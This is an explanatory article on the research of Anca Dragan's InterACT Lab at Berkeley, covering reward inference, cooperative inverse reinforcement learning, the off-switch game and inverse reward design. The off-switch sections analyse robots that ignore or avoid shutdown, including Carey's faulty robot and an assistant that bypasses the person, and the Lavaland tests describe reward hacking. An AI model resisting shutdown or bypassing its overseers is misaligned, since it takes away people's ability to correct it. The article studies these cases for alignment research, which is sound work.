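# Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley: reward learning and value alignment

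## What is the InterACT Lab, and why did a robotics group take up alignment?

The InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave around people. Anca Dragan, a roboticist, founded the lab and is now on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people want, which is often not quite what they told it to do. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists alignment as one of the lab's core problems, for language models and recommendation systems as well as for robots and cars.

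Dragan founded the InterACT Lab, according to *Our People*, the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A speaker biography from CIPPRS, a Canadian pattern-recognition society, says that she finished her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015, so the lab must date from that year or soon after. She also helped found Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), a much broader laboratory, and sits on its steering committee.

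The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is separate from InterACT, which is Dragan's own group. CHAI brings together several professors' groups to work on a shared problem. Dragan is one of its principal investigators, and its faculty also includes Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and professors at Princeton, Cornell and Michigan. In practice the two overlap, and Dragan and her students co-wrote much of the work that people associate with CHAI.

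### Rewards and beliefs in a kitchen

Suppose a robot clears the table after dinner. Its programmers write a reward function instead of scripting each movement. The function gives a number to each outcome or action, and the robot searches for the behaviour with the highest total. For example, it might give ten points for every dish in the dishwasher and take off one point per minute. This is a proxy reward, the one the designer wrote down. The true reward is what the designer wants, including things the proxy omits, such as keeping the hand-painted bowl out of the dishwasher and leaving a cup of coffee that someone is still drinking. A robot that maximises the proxy well will put the bowl in the dishwasher and take the coffee away.

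Careful designers run into this too. In her episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan describes how a designer usually picks some test situations, tunes the reward until the robot does the right thing in all of them, and ships it. The robot then encounters a situation the designer never tested, where the reward also has to produce good behaviour.

One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would make a person's behaviour roughly optimal. The robot seldom finds a single answer, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and updates it as evidence arrives.

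To do this the robot needs some assumption about how wants turn into actions. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which Dragan traces to utility maximisation in economics. If $R(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, the model gives the probability of choosing it as

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ choices are random. As $\beta$ grows, the person approaches a perfect maximiser.

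Suppose a robot watches someone choose between washing a wine glass by hand and putting it in the dishwasher, with $\beta = 1$. The robot considers two possible rewards. If the person cares about the glass, washing by hand is worth 2 and the dishwasher 0, so the probability of washing by hand is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. If the person cares about time, washing by hand is worth 0 and the dishwasher 1, so the probability is $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. The robot starts at even odds and sees the person wash the glass by hand. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the person cares about the glass rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A second evening of hand-washing raises it to 0.91. On the third evening the person is in a hurry and uses the dishwasher, and the belief drops to 0.64.

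The robot's model allows for noise in the person's choices to handle evenings like the third. If the robot had assumed the person was perfectly rational, the first observation would have ruled out "cares about time" and the third would have ruled out "cares about the glass", leaving no explanation.

### Motion that gives away its goal

Dragan's doctoral work used the same inference with the roles swapped, so that a person watches a robot and tries to infer its goal. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), she separates two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two properties conflict when two objects sit close together, because the efficient, expected reach looks nearly the same for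 both objects until late in the movement.

The mathematics starts from a cost for each trajectory, half the integral of squared velocity, and the predictable planner simply minimises it. The legible planner needs a model of the observer. Write $C$ for the cost of the path so far, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and $V_G(Q)$ for the cheapest cost of getting from $Q$ to goal $G$. The observer's probability for $G$ is then

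$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto \frac{e^{-C - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

The observer judges how wasteful the path would be if $G$ were the goal, and considers the goals with the least waste most likely. This is the noisily rational model again, with cost in place of reward and the robot as the agent being observed. The planner picks the trajectory that keeps the probability of the real goal high throughout, giving extra weight to the early part.

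When a robot arm optimised this score while reaching for the right-hand of two objects, it swung further to the right than it needed to, although Dragan had not coded that in. Animators teach this as the principle of exaggeration.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to guess which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only reaches the goal and avoids collisions. Predictable motion beat functional motion clearly, and legible beat predictable by a smaller margin. The functional condition was a somewhat weak baseline, since the experimenters generated several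 functional paths and chose the least legible. Some participants thought the robot was trying to deceive them. The comparison between legible and predictable motion doesn't have that problem, though 18 people is a small sample.

The most telling result in the thesis for the later history may be that, in some scenes, the optimiser could raise the legibility score indefinitely by making the motion stranger and stranger. Dragan capped the trajectory's cost and tested seven caps on 320 people recruited online, who stopped a video as soon as they felt sure where a moving dot was heading. Legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the version with a cap of 320 were less confident than those who saw the version capped at 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The legibility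 score was a proxy reward, in the sense used above. Its model of the observer held for ordinary motion but broke down for the bizarre motion that a strong optimiser produced.

### Cars that plan for the other driver

At Berkeley the lab turned to driving. Self-driving cars of the time mostly treated other cars as moving obstacles, predicting where they would go and staying out of their way. This made them safe but timid. In a 2017 student-journal interview, Craig, Chari and colleagues' *Dynamical Systems*, Dragan described cars that would not merge without a large gap and could sit at an intersection indefinitely because people kept coming.

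Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that other drivers react. They first learned a reward function for human driving by IRL, under the noisily rational assumption. The car then chose its own actions $u_R$ to maximise

$$R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

where $x$ is the state of the road, $R_R$ is the car's reward, and $u_H^*$ is the driver's best response to the car's plan under the learned human reward. During planning the noise disappears and the model driver responds optimally. A later overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes this as an approximation to a leader-follower game. The car moves first, and the simulated human answers without trying to outguess it. Real drivers may be less obliging.

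The optimisation led the car to merge in front of a human driver, predicting that the driver would brake. The car also blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and the human driver went first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. The user study suggested that the car could produce the reactions it planned for, but participants in the lab's driving work sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a monitor, where a misjudged merge put no one in danger.

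In a companion project, Sadigh and colleagues got the car to experiment by adding a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver (formally, the entropy of the car's belief). The car balanced this reward against progress towards its destination. It would nudge towards the next lane and watch how the other driver responded. If the driver slowed, the car's belief shifted towards "defensive" and it could merge.

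In this work, the car learns what the human driver wants in order to predict the driver's actions, then pursues its own objective. The result can suit both parties, but the car may also block two lanes. In the 2017 interview, Dragan gives the gentler example of a robot that hands over a bottle at an angle, so that a person who hasn't thought ahead grips it in a way that makes it easy to put in the cupboard. The method is much the same, but this robot acts to increase the person's reward instead of its own.

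The InterACT Lab took up alignment because it found that reward was harder to specify than it looked, even for something as ordinary as driving style. Dragan and her colleagues expected people to want a car that drove the way they did. A study by Chandrayee Basu in the lab found that people tended to choose a more defensive style than their own, while believing it was their own. A designer who relied on what people said they wanted would therefore have built a car that drove more aggressively than they tended to prefer.

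### Overcooked

By 2019 the most famous results in game-playing AI came from self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if the human blunders. In a cooperative game, the same agent picks the branch that gives both players 8 if the human makes the matching move. If the human blunders, both get 1, the worst possible result. A partner's mistakes therefore lower the agent's score, and they lower it more if the agent hasn't planned for them.

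To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they serve, which means putting three onions in a pot, waiting 20 time steps and plating the soup. The game had five kitchen layouts, including some cramped enough for the cooks to collide and one where neither cook could finish a soup alone.

Some agents were trained without human data, including agents trained by self-play and agents trained within a population of other AI agents. To train an agent that did use human data, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout and used half of the data to fit a model that imitates human moves. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. They fit a second imitation model to the other half of the data and used it in place of a human at test time.

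With the stand-in, the self-play agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves and struggled even to match the plain imitation model. The human-aware agent, which had trained with a human model, did much better. The gap was smaller with real people. Sixty online participants each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent did best in three layouts and roughly matched the best of the others in two. Agent type had a significant overall effect ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In one layout, those agents used only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one.

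The imitation model is also more erratic than a self-play partner, so training with it may help just by exposing an agent to more situations, rather than because the model resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population training should also make an agent robust and did not help, but they didn't rule it out. They also found that a planner with a wrong human model could do much worse than one with the right model, because it got stuck in loops. How much such errors matter later became a large question for the lab.

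Researchers kept using the kitchen after the 2019 study. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes it as widely used in research on human-AI collaboration, and *CooT* (2025) had human players work in it with seven different agents in each of three layouts. As evidence about AI, the 2019 result is limited to small networks, each trained for a single layout.

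### What to optimise

In Overcooked, everybody knows the reward, which is 20 points per soup. When the reward isn't known, a robot has to learn both what people will do and what they want it to do. On the podcast, Dragan presents these problems as connected, because people act to get what they want. The lab already inferred drivers' rewards to predict their behavior, so it had most of the tools for learning what people want a robot to do. It still had to make the inferred reward the robot's own objective.

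Dragan was already a co-principal investigator of CHAI by the spring of 2017, two years before the Overcooked study, and she told her student interviewers that the difficulty of specifying objectives drew her to alignment. Designers overlook corner cases, she said, and as systems get better at optimising the objectives they are given, they end up doing things nobody wanted. She named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot works with a person to find the true objective, as one of the key ideas.

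Her biographies show a change of emphasis. The one for L4DC, a conference on learning and control (*Anca Dragan*), dates from her time as an assistant professor. It describes a lab for human-robot interaction and does not mention alignment. A later one on Underline (*Anca Dragan*) describes alignment as a core problem "since the lab's inception". The early work on objectives supports that claim, though the term "alignment" probably became more prominent as the field grew.

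Dragan dates the idea even earlier. In the abstract of her July 2025 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What to optimize for*, she recalls suspecting as a graduate student that deciding what a machine should optimise is a "deeper and harder" problem than getting the machine to optimise it. Her thesis gives this some support. It has a long chapter on better optimisers, but the robot arm began to exaggerate its movements only after she changed what it was optimising.

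## How should a robot act when only the person knows the goal?

The simplest way to use the reward inference from the driving work to help people would be to give the robot the inferred reward as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with this approach. One, which is easy to fix, is that if people's morning behaviour shows that they want coffee, a robot that copied their reward would try to get coffee for itself when it should be getting it for them.

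The other problem is that IRL assumes the robot is watching someone do a task efficiently, which is a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. Standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching, or for questions the robot might ask, such as what the steam button does.

### A game with one shared reward

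Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a person $H$ and a robot $R$. Many later papers call it an assistance game. Its full definition is the tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of the next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, each representing something the person might want. The game starts with a state and a parameter $\theta$ drawn from a distribution $P_0$ that both players know. Only the person sees $\theta$. At every step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

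The person teaches and the robot learns because a robot that knows more about $\theta$ will earn more reward for both of them, not because the definition requires them to.

Games in which players see different things are extremely hard to solve, because each player's plan depends on what the others may have seen, and the possible histories multiply at every step. In CIRL the only private information is $\theta$, which the person learns once, at the start. The game can therefore be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule of the form "if $\theta$ is this, do that". The coordinator doesn't know $\theta$, but can work out how likely each value is from what the person has done so far. Those probabilities are the robot's belief. The best behaviour depends only on the current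 state and this belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember the history.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state. The POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 candidate rewards would give 10,000, however long the game lasted. Solving it is exponentially easier than solving the general problem.

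The problem is still hard, because POMDPs are difficult to solve and the coordinator has a huge number of rules to choose from. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot could agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as clearly infeasible in reality. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still call exact solutions intractable in general. But Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Over $T$ rounds, the pair's total shortfall from a benchmark of about 63% of the best joint performance grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

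### Paperclips and staples

The CIRL paper has a small example of why the person should teach. A person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Let $\theta = 0.49$, a slight preference for staples. The person's efficient choice is to make two staples. A robot that expects efficient choices then infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and its average estimate becomes 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on this average is optimal once the robot has nothing more to learn. At 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta$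 is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4. Making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51 for any $\theta$. These totals are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.45, and by symmetry the upper limit is $51/92$, or about 0.55. Between those values the person should make one of each, whereas an efficient demonstrator would do so only at exactly 0.5. So if the robot runs IRL, the person's best response can be to violate IRL's assumption that they demonstrate efficiently. Designers should expect experienced users to do this.

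Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested a larger case, a robot on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The "person" steered for the first half of the time. The robot inferred a reward from the path, then acted alone from a random starting point. The efficient demonstrator drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to make the path resemble what the true reward would produce on average, and in the illustrated case it visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one).

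The experiment used an algorithm instead of human participants, and the algorithm knew exactly how the robot would learn. The result supports the claim that teaching would help, but it doesn't show whether people teach this way. A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and regret was lowest in the middle of the range. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that share a best path.

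A robot that doesn't expect teaching can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side, and shape B needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. For a robot that assumes plain expert behaviour, this is only weak evidence for A, since someone building B would make the same move half the time. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of B, it still favours B and puts the last block on top. Starting with a block on top would also have led to B, so the person has no way to get A.

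A robot that expects the person to teach it also reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. This works from any starting belief, and the person loses nothing by signalling. The proof covers only games where signalling has no downside for the person, and it holds only in the limit where the person is perfectly rational.

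### The off switch

Correction matters most when somebody wants to turn a machine off. Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" sums up the worry: a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their game the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U_a$, which the robot doesn't know. It can

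- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth $U_a$;
- defer, by announcing the action and waiting, so that the person either allows it (worth $U_a$) or switches the robot off (worth 0);
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Write $\pi^H(U_a)$ for the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

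$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

A rational person allows the action exactly when it would benefit them. The theorem is that $\Delta$ is then never negative, and is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, so the person reaching for the switch is evidence that the action was a bad idea. A power cut caused by lightning would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have reason to protect itself against one.

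Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. A rational person would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, and $\Delta = 6 - 2 = 4$.

If the person makes the wrong call at a rate $e$, deferring yields $6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$. This falls below 2 when $e$ exceeds 0.4, so the robot then does better by ignoring the switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

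A fixed error rate is rather harsh, since under the noisily rational model people seldom get the high-stakes choices wrong. With that model, and a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\dot{\pi}^H\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how sharply the person's approval rises with the action's value. The second is the loss from being overridden at random, where $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game for a robot that cannot assume the person is always rational, without relying on this particular model of error.

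### Does the argument hold up?

Most of the criticism concerns what the robot has to believe. As the robot becomes certain, its incentive to defer goes to zero. In the example above, suppose the robot assigns probability $p \geq 1/2$ to the good outcome. Deferring then beats acting only if $e < 1 - p$, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At $p = 0.99$, the person must err less than 1% of the time.

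One might reply that a robot that is right 99% of the time should mostly carry on. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell similarly argued that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. This seems right, provided the robot's confidence is justified.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in simulation, the robot had more incentive to defer but became less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more options. They also noted a limitation of their model, which assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could get the same information elsewhere might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide.

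In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when the confidence isn't justified. In one of Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$, with both values of $\theta$ equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky action at 2 or +54. It takes the risky action whatever the person advises, and learning $\theta$ doesn't help, because the mistake is in a part of the reward that the robot treats as certain. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can offset.

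Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have earned, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the switch brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain.

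Milli and colleagues proposed a check for bad models. The robot obeys for a while, tests whether its model predicts the person's orders, and keeps obeying permanently if it doesn't. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software treats a better and a worse action as the same. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check and then repeats the worse action forever.

The theorem assumes a correct prior and a correct model, and Carey agrees that it holds under those assumptions. The objection is still serious, because people want an off switch mainly in case something in the design has gone wrong. Carey suggests a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify and which would keep working when the rest of the system is broken. Carey thinks it could probably fit inside CIRL.

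*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies to a machine that is already trying to maximise the person's utility, and that building such a machine is an open problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a premise that the robot has this goal "by design", so their result describes what would follow if engineers could build it.

The third line of criticism leaves the robot's beliefs and the person's rationality intact. In *The Off-Switch Game* the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four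 combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair then earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers on modern code. This earns $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, more than any other policy. So a perfectly rational person and a perfectly helpful assistant do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

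Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person may be bad even though the assistant does it for the person's benefit, because the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what people care about. A designer might therefore reasonably accept a lower payoff in return for more deference. They also show that always deferring is optimal again if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate all of it.

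Partly closing the information gap between the person and the assistant can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, this happens when the person can see the full version number, because the extra knowledge makes a better division of labour possible. In other games, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question whether real situations often look like this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from their game and tries to guarantee deference with a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty connected to whether the off switch still works.

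### Scaling up in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems, with perhaps ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley group that included Dragan and Russell, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person sees the plan. Both can place and break blocks, and each correct change earns 1 point while each incorrect one loses 1. More than $10^{400}$ goals are possible, although the ones used are houses that people had built, so they have some regularity.

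PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even after Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted its rewards and training, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Training with that reward no longer solves the assistance game, and they warn that it could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from working.

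AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Such a search depends on predicting the reward for each move and what happens next, and here both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. So a neural network is trained to predict, from what has happened so far, which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to choose an action. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search turned off after training, so the gain didn't come from extra computation during play.

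The simulated person had to be realistic, as the Overcooked study would suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games and compared eight human models. Models that maximised reward, including one close to the noisily rational model, predicted real moves badly and built much faster than people did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built more slowly than people. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined both approaches, starting a search for reward from imitated human moves.

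They then compared the finished assistant with two others trained the way language models usually are. One learned to predict human building moves, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant (supervised fine-tuning).

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Block actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
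| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built a house four times after a practice round, once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert who couldn't see the plan either. The order varied, and nobody knew which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

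This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful size. The comparison with mainstream training is weaker, because the fine-tuned assistant had only about nine games of expert help to imitate and the study didn't include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on people's judgements of a model's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because it is hard to judge a single step to the left or right in isolation. The assistant also trained against a fixed human model, so training didn't include the mutual adaptation in the original theory, where the person teaches because the robot is learning. The study didn't test shutdown.

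Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might apply to language models, though they didn't build such a system. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would have the real task description.

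*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program, such as boilerplate code, and leaves the design decisions to the person. The prediction-only assistant in Minecraft similarly acted when it was confident of the person's next move, but it barely helped. A program may have more parts that are safe to predict than a Minecraft game does.

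## How can a machine infer what people want, and what if it misreads them?

In an assistance game, the robot learns its goal from a person who is present while it works. Most machines get their goal before deployment, from a designer who writes a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and should consider where the designer expected it to work.

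### A written reward as evidence

In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. It hasn't occurred to her that there might be lava, so she doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

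Inverse reward design starts from a path $\xi$ with feature counts $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. The reward for the path is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Write $w^*$ for the true weights, $\tilde w$ for the ones Alice wrote down and $\tilde M$ for her training environment. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, and calls the average feature counts of that behaviour $\tilde\phi$. It then assumes that Alice is noisily rational about writing rewards:

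$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

So Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true reward. The number $\beta$ sets how skilled a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

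The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. The robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one, so it can't compute the sum exactly. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over paths instead, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the feature counts, and runs IRL as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations with those counts.

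The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z$, so it has no effect, and the robot's belief about lava stays at the prior.

Suppose the prior makes every value from −10 to +10 per lava cell equally likely. A shortcut crosses two lava cells, and a detour adds four steps, each with a reward of −1. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes the shortcut. A cautious planner compares the worst cases, −20 for the shortcut and −4 for the detour, and takes the detour. The inference therefore protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew sample rewards from the robot's belief and chose the path that did best under the worst of them. This worked better when they took the worst case separately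 at each step, because no single sample then had to assign a low reward to every kind of terrain.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, the test maps were 5% lava, and the measure was how often the robot entered a lava cell. There were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, which never appeared in training. The literal robot drove over lava and the inverse-reward-design robot avoided it.
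- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agreed in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot was drawn to the false targets. The other robot entered them less often and preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.
- **Raw observations.** There was no lava indicator, only 50 noisy readings per cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of safe terrain. The results were much like those in the first two conditions.
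- **Classifier.** The designer put the reward on the output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. Every method did worse. The literal robot often met at least one lava cell that the classifier took for a target, and inverse reward design also failed more often, because the classifier distorts the readings in a way that a linear reward can't easily undo.

The fourth condition is probably the closest to how engineers build such systems, so the weaker result there matters. No human designers took part. The experimenters drew the proxies at random or fixed them in advance, so the study tests the inference but not whether real designers make the kinds of mistake it assumes.

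The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve planning problems to interpret its reward. It makes the robot overcautious too, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer questions.

### Comparisons, pushes and demonstrations

People give away what they want in many other ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put most of them into one framework. A person's behaviour counts as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and a "grounding" $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, which is the thing that has a reward. The noisily rational model then gives

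$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The kinds of feedback differ only in $C$ and $\psi$:

| What the person does | Options | What the choice translates to |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two motions | The two motions shown | The motion they pick |
| Gives a demonstration | Every motion they could have shown | The motion they show |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
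| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The motion so far, then standing still |
| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | The behaviour it produces in training |

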